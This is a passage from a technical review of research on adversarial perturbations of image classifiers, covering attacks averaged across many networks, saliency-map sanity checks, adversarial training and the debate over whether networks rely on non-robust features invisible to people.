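| ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 31.1% | 89.8% | 38.0% |
| Inception-V3 | 71.0% | 24.1% | 70.8% | 45.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 86.4% | 37.1% | 90.2% | 56.0% |

The leakage is informative because the attack was designed to prevent it. We would not expect a perturbation that only weakened ostrich features to make the networks classify a jellyfish as a zebra, so these perturbations must add something that the networks associate with the target class, whatever the photograph shows. The percentages do not measure whether people would recognise it. Akhtar and colleagues report regular geometric patterns in the perturbations, but to show features of the target clearly they used a version like the 2020 attack, which pushes photographs of every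 class towards the target and includes the sharpening step.

Both papers argue that such patterns weaken the case that networks and people rely on different features. The results do show that ordinary networks respond strongly to some patterns that people can recognise. But a perturbation that must work on many photographs is much more constrained than one made for a single photograph. The recognisable pattern might be the best way to perturb many photographs at once, yet form only a small part of a perturbation made for one. Comparing the pattern with ordinary targeted perturbations for the same network and target class would show how much of it those perturbations contain.

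### One perturbation for 64 networks

Liu and colleagues built each perturbation to work on many networks at once, instead of on many photographs. Their study, first released in 2024 and revised in December 2025, used up to 64 source models of varied designs. They attacked 100 photographs with five target classes (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), limited each change to 8/255, or about 0.03, and tested the results on seven other networks.

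They summarise the steady gain from each doubling of the number of models with the formula

success rate = α log T + C,

where T is the number of source models, and α and C are constants fitted to the results. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. Liu and colleagues ran into this limit with untargeted attacks, which succeeded so easily that they had to reduce the maximum change to 2/255 to see the trend.

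They also offer a theorem on why more models should help. Let x* be the altered image with the lowest average loss over all possible networks, where a low loss means that networks favour the target class. Let x̂ be the image with the lowest average loss over the T networks in the attack. If those networks are independent random draws from the whole population, under certain conditions the distance between x̂ and x* shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and the extra loss from using x̂ instead of x* in proportion to 1/T. Going from 16 to 64 networks should therefore halve the distance and cut the extra loss to a quarter.

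The reasoning resembles the calculation for averaged noise. At x*, the gradients of all possible networks average to zero. The average gradient of a random sample of T networks typically has a size proportional to 1/√T, which moves the lowest point of the loss by a proportional amount. Near its lowest point, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the increase is proportional to 1/T.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are not independent draws, because all were trained on ImageNet, and that the theorem does not directly explain the logarithmic formula. The proof also assumes that the average gradient is zero at the best image, which may not be true when the 8/255 limit stops the attack from going further.

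The theorem also describes what happens with a very large number of networks, and 64 is far too few. For cross-entropy loss, the theorem gives an extra loss of about D/(2T), where D is the number of pixel values and T is the number of networks. With 150,528 pixel values and 64 networks, that is about 1,176, while the losses Liu and colleagues measured were between 0 and 10.

Even with unlimited networks, the theorem would not determine what the perturbation looks like. The image that best fools all the networks could contain a clear cat or a pattern people cannot recognise.

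### When gradients conflict

Liu and colleagues found that averaged gradients shrink towards zero as the number of networks grows, and they call this gradient conflict. They measured the average gradient after ten steps of MI-FGSM, a version of BIM that carries over part of the direction from earlier steps, using between 1 and 30 networks. They describe the attack as eventually stopping completely.

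That description is too strong. MI-FGSM rescales the gradient and then uses only its signs, so even a tiny gradient produces a full-sized step. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, MI-FGSM still succeeded more often as the number of networks grew, although it did worse than methods designed to reduce the conflict.

An average can also shrink because it is losing noise, which makes it more informative even as it gets weaker. Suppose each network's gradient at one pixel value has a shared part of size 1 and an independent part with a typical size of 10. The typical size of the whole gradient is about 10 for one network, 2.1 for an average of 30, and 1.2 for an average of 270. The shared part accounts for 1%, 23% and 73% of the squared size, respectively.

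Menn and colleagues rely on this. Their averaged perturbations are also much weaker than the originals, but they rescale them for display and use only the signs when they test attack strength. Gradient conflict therefore doesn't contradict their results. It would only if nothing meaningful remained after the shrinking, and the size of the average gradient doesn't show whether anything did.

The timing of the measurement also matters, because after ten steps the attack may already have made most of the changes the networks agree on, leaving mainly their disagreements. The average gradient is also zero at a local minimum of the average loss, even if the individual gradients are large. A small average could therefore mean that the attack has reached such a minimum, perhaps a poor one, rather than that the networks' gradients were meaningless from the start.

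To reduce the conflict, Liu and colleagues used the common weakness attack (CWA). In each step, CWA makes a small change for each network in turn, then uses the total change to choose the direction of the main step. This favours changes that help fool several networks at once.

### Optimising together and averaging afterwards

Menn and colleagues average finished perturbations, so no network affects the attack on another, and they don't test whether the average fools any of the networks until the end. In Liu and colleagues' method, all the networks contribute to a single perturbation, and each computes its gradient on an image that the others have already helped to change.

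This difference could explain why distant pairs may work for one method and not for the other. In separate attacks, the perturbation for one network may add a snake on the left of the car, while the perturbation for another adds one on the right. In a joint attack, a faint curve on the left that slightly raises the snake score for both networks could be strengthened there, so that the attack produces a snake in one position. Averaging finished perturbations can't correct the mismatch in position.

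Liu and colleagues' pictures are consistent with this account. Their photographs were chosen at random from a varied collection, so many of the original and target classes were probably unrelated. Even so, they report that the perturbations looked more like the target as they added source models. At a much larger perturbation limit of 64/255, they point to cats' fur, vehicles' tyres, ships' cargo, deer's antlers and birds' feathers.

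Liu and colleagues judged this trend by eye and report no ratings by people who did not know the target. Such ratings would matter because someone who expects a deer can more easily find antlers in a faint pattern. The examples at 64/255 also allow changes eight times larger than in the main experiment, and they describe the task at that size as closer to generating an image than to attacking one.

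They suggest that success and interpretability are closely related. Both increase with the number of networks, but that alone does not show that one causes the other. The evidence would be stronger if, among perturbations built from the same number of networks, the ones people recognised most easily also fooled the most test models.

### Noise inside the attack

Liu and colleagues' main attack also randomises its inputs, so its pictures cannot show what happens without added noise. The attack combines CWA with a method from *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Before computing each gradient, this method adds fresh Gaussian noise to the image and splits the result into spatial frequencies, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. It then multiplies each frequency by a random factor close to 1 and converts the result back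 into an image. The method averages the gradients from several such images, which smooths them much as averaging over noisy copies does.

Long and colleagues designed the method to imitate a larger set of networks. They argue that different networks generally rely on the same regions of a photograph, because the object is in one place, but on different spatial frequencies. If they are right, averaging over networks should preserve the position and rough outline of an object better than its fine texture.

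Randomising the inputs clearly affects Liu and colleagues' results. For two of the target classes and three test models, CWA succeeded 36% to 69% of the time without randomisation and 58% to 79% with it. Using more networks probably helps even without randomisation, since success also rose with the number of networks for MI-FGSM, which doesn't randomise the image. But Liu and colleagues do not compare how perturbations look with and without randomisation.

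The noise-free repeat of the averaging experiment cannot fill this gap, because Menn and colleagues ran it only for untargeted attacks. Their 2022 preprint adds a few noise-free CIFAR-10 examples, also untargeted, in which averages over 66 networks show coarse but visible outlines. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, the clearest patterns made without adding noise are those of Jalwana and colleagues, whose attack averages over different photographs instead. Researchers could test whether many networks can produce a recognisable object from a single unaltered photograph by repeating Liu and colleagues' attack with CWA alone and asking people to name the target from the perturbations.

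## Evidence from saliency maps and input gradients

Saliency maps come from almost the same calculation as gradient-based perturbations, so evidence about one is relevant to the other. Saliency maps averaged over many networks match the photographed object well, which supports the averaging experiment. However, some kinds of saliency map show a clear outline of the object even when the network has learned nothing, so averaged perturbations might do the same.

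### The saliency maps inside a perturbation

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of one class score. An attack such as BIM uses the gradient of the loss instead, but for cross-entropy loss this is a combination of the gradients for the separate classes:

gradient of the loss = (p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + …) − g_true,

where gₖ is the gradient of the score for class k, pₖ is the probability the network gives that class, and g_true is the gradient for the true class.

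Suppose a network gives a photograph of a tree frog an 87.5% probability of "tree frog" and a 12.5% probability of "chameleon". The formula reduces to 0.125 × (g_chameleon − g_frog), so the attack's first step follows the chameleon map minus the frog map. Across 270 networks, the attack always subtracts the true class's map, but it may add a chameleon map for one network and a lizard map for another. This could explain why averages of untargeted perturbations mostly show a negative of the photographed object and little of any other class.

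The comparison is limited because BIM uses only the signs of the gradient, and its later steps start from an image it has already changed. Saliency maps often discard the signs and show only how strongly each pixel affects the score. If brightening a pixel raises the score in one network and lowers it in another, the two effects cancel in an averaged perturbation but add up in an average of unsigned maps. An averaged saliency map can therefore show an outline that an averaged perturbation would not.

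### A consensus among bird classifiers

In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) averaged saliency maps from 81 ImageNet networks and from 85 bird classifiers. They made the bird classifiers by training ImageNet networks further on CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs with labels marking every pixel of the bird.

SmoothGrad and LIME were used to make the maps. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the photograph. LIME doesn't use gradients. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, hides random selections of patches, and records how the network's output changes. It then fits a linear formula that gives each patch a weight.

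For SmoothGrad, Li and colleagues rescaled each network's map to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the maps across networks. For LIME, they squared each network's patch weights, divided them by the overall size of that network's map, and averaged the results across networks. They call the average the consensus.

They compared the maps with the labelled birds using average precision. This measure goes through the pixels from most to least important and, at each bird pixel, takes the share of pixels so far that belong to the bird. The score is the mean of these shares. If the first, second and fourth of six pixels belong to the bird, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the score is about 0.92. A random ranking of all the pixels in a photograph would score about the fraction of the picture that the bird covers.

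With both methods, the consensus scored higher than any of the 85 individual networks. With LIME, a random selection of about 15 networks did nearly as well as the full set. These results fit Menn and colleagues' idea that different networks respond to different parts of an object. They would also occur if every network responded to the whole bird and averaging only removed noise. Average precision cannot distinguish removing noise from filling in missing parts.

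More accurate networks also produced maps that matched the birds better. The correlation between accuracy and average precision was 0.927 for LIME and 0.916 for SmoothGrad. With LIME, AlexNet had an average precision of 0.343 at 50.7% accuracy, while DPN-131 had 0.643 at 80.0%. Correlations this strong would be hard to explain if the maps only traced edges in the photograph.

But the networks differ in design, and the designs that classify best might produce clearer maps for some other reason. Part of the correlation also comes from a few small networks that did badly on both measures. The correlation is weaker among the better networks. The most accurate, a ResNeXt-152 at 83.4%, scored only 0.613 with LIME. Scoring the maps of a single network at several points during its training would separate the effect of learning from that of design.

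The LIME maps also get some of their shape from the photograph itself. LIME draws the patches by grouping similar pixels, so their borders tend to follow the edge of the bird before the network has any influence. The network's responses determine only which patches matter. Squaring the weights removes their signs, so positive and negative weights from different networks cannot cancel.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used only well-known, high-performing networks and that each photograph has one main object. They include an example with several objects and note that the consensus in such photographs may not always match the objects' outlines. Photographs with several objects would also be a useful test for averaged perturbations, because when a shark is the only thing in the picture with strong edges, a shark outline in the averaged perturbation could mean that the networks recognise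 sharks or just that they respond to edges.

### Outlines without learning

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes in brightness, without any training or information about classes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that its output can look strikingly like a saliency map. They proposed two tests for whether a saliency method depends on what a network has learned.

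The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and checked whether the saliency map changed. The second test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

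| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Takes the gradient of the class score | Passed |
| SmoothGrad | Averages the gradient over noisy copies | Changed substantially with shuffled labels |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients to weight the responses of the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply a gradient, or an average of several, by the image | Mixed: the signs changed but the object stayed visible |
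| Guided Backpropagation | Removes negative values as the gradient passes back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backpropagation | Failed |

The results were mixed because some methods multiply by the image, which puts the image itself into the map. A bird therefore remained visible even after several blocks of the network had random weights. BIM, CW and DeepFool, the attacks that Menn and colleagues averaged, do not multiply by the image. They use plain gradients, which passed the randomisation test.

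In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why Guided Backpropagation fails. In a network with random weights, a filter passes on a signal only if the filter at least slightly resembles the image patch it is applied to. Guided Backpropagation adds up these filters using only positive weights, so the slight resemblances accumulate until they reproduce the patch. The plain gradient gives about half of the filters negative weights, so the resemblances cancel.

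They proved that, in a small convolutional network with many random filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately recovers the input image, while the plain gradient looks like Gaussian noise. They saw the same difference in a VGG-16 with random weights, so it isn't limited to small networks.

Even so, the plain gradient of an untrained network can trace the edges in an image. Adebayo and colleagues showed this with a network that has a single random filter. The network slides the filter across the image, sets negative results to zero, and sums the rest to get its score.

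A simpler version uses a row of pixels with values 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, and a filter that computes twice the right-hand value minus the left-hand value for each neighbouring pair. A pixel in a flat area belongs to two pairs, which contribute +2 and −1, so its gradient is 1. The pair that straddles the edge gives 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which the network sets to zero, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. The two pixels at the edge therefore have gradients of 2 and −1, and the edge stands out even though the network has learned nothing.

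This network adds its filter responses, all with a positive sign. If another untrained network subtracted them instead, every gradient would reverse, and the edge would cancel in an average of the two. Edges may not cancel across trained networks, since training could give them filters that respond to edges in similar ways.

### A control with untrained networks

These results suggest a direct test of whether the averaged shapes depend on learning. To measure what the architectures contribute, researchers could give the 270 source models random weights, repeat the attacks on the same photographs, and ask people to name the objects in the averages. Repeating the test with networks trained on shuffled labels would show the effect of training on real photographs without learning what a shark is. If either average showed the shark as clearly as the original did, a recognisable shark would not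 be evidence that the networks had learned to recognise sharks.

Nie and colleagues' results suggest that the untrained networks would produce only static, but this may depend on which class's score the attack lowers. An untrained network ranks classes arbitrarily, so its top-ranked class may not be the photograph's true class, and the attack could lower the score of either. Lowering the score of the top-ranked class could produce a faint negative of the photograph even though the network has learned nothing.

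A linear classifier with random weights shows why. The highest-scoring class is the one whose weights happen to match the photograph best, and an attack lowers its score by subtracting those weights. The match is tiny in any one network, but it remains when the subtracted weights are averaged over many networks, while the rest of the weights differ at random and cancel. With 1,000 classes and 150,528 pixel values, the cosine similarity between the subtracted weights and the photograph would be about 0.008 for one network and 0.14 for an average over 270. Attacking the true class largely avoids this, because its random weights are as likely to oppose the photograph as to match it.

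The same effect might contribute to the averages from trained networks, which usually rank the true class first. In a linear classifier with no constant term, a class can score well above zero only if its weights somewhat resemble the photograph. Part of the masking effect could then arise because the networks classify the photograph correctly, whatever features they use. Deep networks have constant terms and are not linear, so it is hard to say how large this part would be. Running the untrained control on both classes would give a rough idea of its size.

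Menn and colleagues' MNIST experiment with pure noise counts against edge tracing as a full explanation, because the input had no digit edges to trace. The ImageNet averages can also fool unseen networks, but this is weaker evidence, because the outline could come from edges while something else in the perturbation fools the networks.

### Whether gradients show what a network relies on

A saliency map that passes the randomisation test depends on the network's weights, but it may not pick out the pixels the network relies on. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a network that processes an image as a set of patches. The maps changed greatly when the weights were random, and the paper took this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. Results for plain gradients suggest more caution in drawing that conclusion.

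In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built a dataset in which they knew where the useful information was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

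Networks reached 99.99% accuracy on these images. Blanking out the square almost never changed their answers, so they must have relied on the digit, yet their gradients also highlighted the square's block. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They concluded that an ordinary network's gradient for one image also highlights places where useful features appear in other images, an effect they call feature leakage.

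They also proved a version of this for a very wide network with one hidden layer. On simplified data where the useful block can be in any of several positions, the gradient is equally large at all of them, including those that are empty in the given image. Averaging over such networks would not remove this leakage, because it would be the same in each one.

Leakage from other photographs is unlikely to produce the outline of one particular shark, since sharks in other photographs have different positions and poses. But it weakens the assumption that a network must have used whatever appears in its gradient. Averaging perturbations from many networks trained on the two-block images would show whether leakage is also a problem for averaged perturbations. If people could recognise the square in the average as easily as the digit, a recognisable shape would not be enough to identify the evidence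 the networks used.

Shah and colleagues ranked the pixels in each real photograph by gradient size. They trained one new network on images that kept only the highest-ranked pixels and another on images that kept only the lowest-ranked. If large gradients mark the most useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate.

For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was less accurate whenever the images kept under 40% of their pixels. For simpler networks, the highest-ranked pixels were more useful on pictures of house numbers but mostly no better than a random selection on pictures of clothing.

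The ResNet result may overstate the problem. Blanking out the highest-ranked pixels can leave a hole in the shape of the object, and the new network could learn to recognise the hole. The result also comes from single networks, whose gradients look like noise on photographs, so a high rank might reflect noise that averaging could remove. Applying the same test to averaged gradients would show whether averaging makes large values a better guide to useful pixels or only makes the picture clearer to people.

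### Readable gradients after adversarial training

Adversarial training makes networks harder to fool by including adversarial images, with their correct labels, in the training data. Networks trained this way did much better in Shah and colleagues' tests. The networks' highest-ranked pixels were more useful than their lowest-ranked ones, and on the two-block images their gradients highlighted the digit and suppressed the square.

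People can also recognise objects in these gradients without averaging over networks. Tsipras and colleagues first reported this in 2019, describing the gradients as "significantly more human-aligned". Menn and colleagues argue that adversarial training works much like their averaging, by removing noise and filling in missing features. They cite earlier work showing that adversarial training in effect reduces the gradient's L2 norm, as long as the gradient stays nearly constant over the size of the attack. Noise adds to this norm without improving accuracy, so training should remove it. They also argue that a smaller norm spreads the gradient more evenly, which would bring in parts of the object that an ordinary network neglects.

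The first half of this explanation has good support. Like the work on Bayesian networks, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) divides a gradient into a part that points along the set of natural images and a part that points away from it. In the earlier example with weights of 5 and −3, the second part makes up 32/34, or 94%, of the gradient's squared length.

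They prove that, for very small random noise, this percentage is also the share of the network's response that comes from changes away from natural images. A network that doesn't respond to such changes must therefore have a gradient that points along natural images. Training can shrink the part of the gradient that points away from natural images without affecting accuracy on them, but shrinking the part that points along them makes the network less sensitive to differences that classification depends on.

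Srinivas and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They made the networks more robust in three ways, including a direct penalty on the size of the gradient, and varied the strength of each. They judged how natural a gradient looked by comparing it with the change that an image-generating model would make to bring the picture closer to a natural image.

As the strength increased, the networks first became less sensitive to changes that lead away from natural images, while their sensitivity to changes that stay among natural images remained about the same. The gradients looked more natural at this stage. At higher strengths, sensitivity to changes that stay among natural images fell too, and both accuracy and gradient quality declined.

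The penalty on gradient size uses no adversarial images, so shrinking the gradient can be enough to make it readable. But the effect depends on which part of the gradient shrinks. Once the noise has gone, further shrinking removes useful features, so a smaller gradient is not always more readable. This is compatible with Menn and colleagues' account, which doesn't predict where the improvement will stop. The measure of naturalness also came from a network rather than from people. Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training has this effect on deep networks.

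The claim about spreading is weaker. Menn and colleagues use a linear classifier with two pixels of equal value, so the score depends only on the sum of the two weights. The table compares three pairs of weights with the same sum. The last two columns give the fall in score per unit of ε when the attack limits the L-infinity norm or the L2 norm of the change.

| Weights | Sum | Fall under an L-infinity attack | Fall under an L2 attack |
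|---|---|---|---|
| 5, −3 | 2 | 8 | 5.8 |
| 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |

Training against either attack favours eliminating the opposing weights 5 and −3, which removes noise. Only training against the L2 attack favours weights of 1 and 1 over 2 and 0. Training against L-infinity attacks therefore does not favour spreading the weights, but Shah and colleagues found that the gradients of networks trained this way also become readable.

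In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, the useful number could be in any of five positions. An ordinary network's gradient was equally large at all five, while the gradient of a network trained against L-infinity attacks was concentrated on the position that held the useful number in that example. Training against L2 attacks also concentrated the gradient on the digit in the two-block images. Shah and colleagues cite other work that suggests adversarial training makes explanations sparser.

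Both could be true at different scales. Training might concentrate the gradient on the object while spreading it more evenly within the object, and only the second effect would fill in missing parts. To help test this, researchers could use Li and colleagues' labelled birds to train two networks of the same design, one normally and one adversarially. They could then average each network's gradients over many noisy copies of each image to reduce the noise, and measure how evenly the result covers the bird. If the adversarially trained network's gradients covered the head, wings and tail more evenly, that would support Menn and colleagues' explanation. If the only difference were a weaker gradient in the background, the removal of noise and leakage would be enough to explain why that network's gradients are easier to read.

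## Evidence for features people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues instead think adversarial training makes gradients readable because it discourages networks from using predictive patterns that mean nothing to people. If ordinary networks rely on such patterns, the part of a perturbation that alters them would stay unrecognisable however many perturbations were averaged.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

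Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image is. They rescale every feature so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of

y · f(x)

over all images x is above zero, so that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has changed every image, within a fixed limit, to make y · f(x) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

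Suppose furriness has an average of 0.8, a fine texture has an average of 0.3, and an attacker can lower either by 0.5. Furriness is robust because it drops to 0.3 and still points to the right class, while the texture is non-robust because it drops to −0.2 and points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use both features.

These definitions do not mention people. Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but a brittle feature is not necessarily incomprehensible. If a small change reverses a feature while the photograph looks the same, people cannot be relying on that feature much. They might still recognise the pattern once a researcher isolates and enlarges it, as Menn and colleagues did with their averages.

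### Learning from mislabelled images

To show that non-robust features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that seem to have the wrong labels:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. They chose a new class for each training image and perturbed the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class.
3. They replaced the image's label with the new class.
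4. They trained another network from scratch on the perturbed images and new labels.
5. They tested this network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

A horse in the new training set might be labelled "ship", although it still looks like a horse. In one version, the team chose the new label at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule based on the old label, so that every horse was labelled "ship", for example. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet groups photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

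| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, tied new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | About 11% |

The networks must have learned most of what they knew about the classes from the perturbations. With random labels, some of their accuracy could come from slight traces of the new class's robust features in the perturbations, because the visible content of the photographs is unrelated to the new labels. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh that measured this effect and found that it accounts for only a small amount of the accuracy.

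The tied version closes the loophole by making the visible content misleading. A network that learned to label horse shapes as ships would misclassify every unaltered horse and do worse than guessing, but the networks scored 43.7% and 64.4%.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks of five designs on tied images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations more often fooled the designs that learned more from these images. One would expect this if perturbations transfer because networks learn similar non-robust features.

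### Could the hidden features be recognisable?

Menn and colleagues explain the relabelling results differently. They think the perturbations contain recognisable features of the new class, hidden by noise, and that the new network learns the class from those features.

The tied version is a problem for the simplest form of this reply. Suppose the rule pushes cats towards "tiger" and tigers towards "hen". Suppose also that tiger stripes have a strength of 1 in photographs of tigers and 0 in all others, and that the attack can change this strength by at most 0.1. The images labelled "tiger" are then cats with stripes of strength 0.1, while the images labelled "hen" are tigers with stripes of at least 0.9. The new network would learn that strong stripes mean "hen", so it would call a real tiger a hen. Faint copies of the features people normally use therefore cannot explain the result, because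 the full-strength features appear under the wrong labels.

The new network can learn the right association from the perturbation only if the perturbation outweighs the feature's original strength in the image. Suppose the crisp edges of the stripes are a separate feature with a strength of just 0.05 in a tiger photograph. The attack raises it to 0.1 in the cats labelled "tiger" and lowers it to −0.05 in the tigers labelled "hen". The new network now learns to associate crisp edges with tigers, which also works on real photographs.

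A feature that the attack can reverse in this way is non-robust by definition. The tied version is therefore strong evidence that non-robust features are useful, but it does not show that they are meaningless to people. Menn and colleagues could still be right that the perturbations contain recognisable shapes, as long as the networks respond to small details of those shapes.

There is also little direct evidence that these perturbations contain recognisable features. They are targeted, come from a single network, and often link unrelated classes. Menn and colleagues expect recognisable features to cancel when they average perturbations for unrelated classes, so their pictures cannot show what the relabelled images contain.

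### Small parts of recognisable patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features respond to parts of patterns people recognise, though these parts may look meaningless alone. For example, a network might respond to a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They call such features entangled with robust ones. The alternative is that non-robust features respond to quirks of the dataset unrelated to the visible object.

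To decide between these possibilities, Springer and colleagues trained networks on relabelled images and tested them on images in which only robust features should be useful. They made each test image by altering a random photograph until it produced activations similar to those of a second photograph in the last layer before the output of an adversarially trained network. They gave it the second photograph's label. If non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones, a network that had learned only non-robust features should do no better than guessing.

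| Training labels | CIFAR-10 test images | ImageNet-9 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Random new labels | 21.4–23.4% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Tied new labels | 11.1–14.3% | 21.8–24.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | About 11% |

The ranges cover test images made with adversarially trained networks of four different strengths. With tied labels, the CIFAR-10 scores are barely above chance, but Springer and colleagues point out that without entanglement they should be below chance, because the visible content misled the networks during training. The ImageNet-9 scores are more convincing, at about twice chance.

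The conclusion depends on how well the test images exclude non-robust features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary network on images made in much the same way. Attacks on this network could still exploit non-robust features, so they concluded that the images had contained some. Leftover features could have raised the scores of Springer and colleagues' networks even without entanglement. Crawford and colleagues favour entanglement, however, and suggest that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones, which would make the two impossible to separate completely.

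Springer and colleagues also report that perturbations made on adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made on ordinary networks. Since adversarially trained networks have readable gradients, this suggests that ordinary networks respond to patterns people can recognise. The result does not show how much of an ordinary network's own perturbation consists of such patterns.

### Features that only labelled training uses

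A feature can help a network predict labels without telling it much else about the image. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features remain useful when networks learn in other ways. (This is not the team that averaged saliency maps for birds.)

They compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that do not use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to respond similarly to altered versions of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's internal responses and measured the classifier's accuracy.

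The training images came from the matching procedure that Springer and colleagues used for their test images. Matching the responses of an adversarially trained network gave a "robust" set, and matching those of an ordinary network gave a "non-robust" set. Li and colleagues divided the accuracy from training on each set by the accuracy from training on the original images, and took the lowest ratio across the four training methods as the score.

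On CIFAR-10, the robust set scored 0.791 and the non-robust set 0.307. With training on labels, the only kind Ilyas and colleagues considered, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.854 and 0.823. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training and hold little real information about the image.

The low score may be due to the features being faint rather than having little meaning. An image in the non-robust set still looks like the random photograph it started from, and only the faint changes match its label. Learning those changes helps a method that trains on labels. A method that fills in missing patches is more likely to learn the photograph's visible content, which is unrelated to the label.

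Li and colleagues also found that adversarial images transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same. So networks trained on ImageNet labels may all have learned the same shortcuts, and averaging perturbations from 270 such networks would preserve them. A stricter test would include networks trained without labels, each with a linear classifier added. Shortcuts specific to labelled training should then weaken in the average, while features that all the networks use should remain.

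### Why a network can learn from perturbations

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, show mathematically how a perturbation can hold enough information to teach a network the classes. They study two classes and a network with one hidden layer, and assume that the training images are nearly at right angles to one another, so that the products of their matching pixel values add up to almost zero. After very long training, the network's answer for a new image z depends only on the sign of

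F(z) = Σₙ λₙ yₙ (xₙ · z),

where xₙ is a training image, yₙ is its label (+1 or −1), λₙ is a positive weight, and xₙ · z is the sum of the products of matching pixel values. In effect, each training image votes for its own class, and images that resemble z count for more.

The strongest attack with a limited L2 norm adds a multiple of Σₙ λₙ yₙ xₙ, or subtracts it if the target is the other class. The perturbation is therefore a faint blend of the training images from the target class minus a blend of those from the other class, so it contains features of both classes.

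The output of a second network trained on the perturbed and relabelled images has a similar formula with two parts. The first part comes from the visible photographs and pushes the output towards their new labels. The second comes from the perturbations and always has the same sign as F(z), so it pushes the output towards the answer the first network would give.

When the new labels are random, the photographs' contributions to the classifier's output largely cancel. For a test image that weakly resembles all the training images, the perturbations' advantage over the photographs grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of images. With tied labels and only two classes, every photograph pushes the output toward the wrong class, so nothing cancels. The main theorem does not cover this case, and Kumano and colleagues need a further assumption to address it. The theory is therefore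 weakest for the most informative version of the experiment. It also requires smaller perturbations than researchers normally use.

Kumano and colleagues do not say whether people could recognise the blend. A blend of centred digits would probably look like blurred digits, which would fit the digits that Menn and colleagues found in single-network MNIST perturbations. A blend of photographs with objects in many positions would be much harder to recognise. However, the blend is the same for every photograph apart from its sign, so this simple model cannot produce the outline of a particular shark where it appears in the photograph.

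In experiments with larger networks, Kumano and colleagues also used perturbations that change only a few pixels. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, where guessing would score 10%.

| Perturbation | MNIST, random labels | MNIST, tied labels | CIFAR-10, random labels | CIFAR-10, tied labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels | 28.4% | 0.71% | 54.9% | 16.8% |
| Limited L2 norm | 92.9% | 38.4% | 77.1% | 42.8% |
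| Limited L-infinity norm | 89.1% | 10.3% | 77.2% | 51.5% |

The networks learned from changes to a few pixels on CIFAR-10, even though such changes cannot show the shape of an object. This supports the view that the useful part of a perturbation need not be recognisable. The evidence is not conclusive, because training combines the changes from thousands of images, and a shape could be spread across them. With the tied labels, the visible content of MNIST images almost completely overrode the few-pixel perturbations.

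They also added perturbations to images of random noise, so that no information could come from an underlying photograph. Networks trained on these images scored 28% to 33% on real MNIST digits but only about 10% on CIFAR-10. Menn and colleagues' attacks on noise produced readable digits, so the MNIST result does not require features that people cannot see.

### Flaws peculiar to one network

Some perturbations teach a network nothing useful. Crawford and colleagues distinguish perturbations that change features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network.

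To tell them apart, they trained four more networks with the same design and data as the network under attack but different random starting weights. They measured how much the perturbation changed the average of the four networks' outputs, then divided that change by the typical difference between unaltered images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the other networks respond as though the image had changed class. A score near 0 means they hardly respond, so the perturbation is probably a bug.

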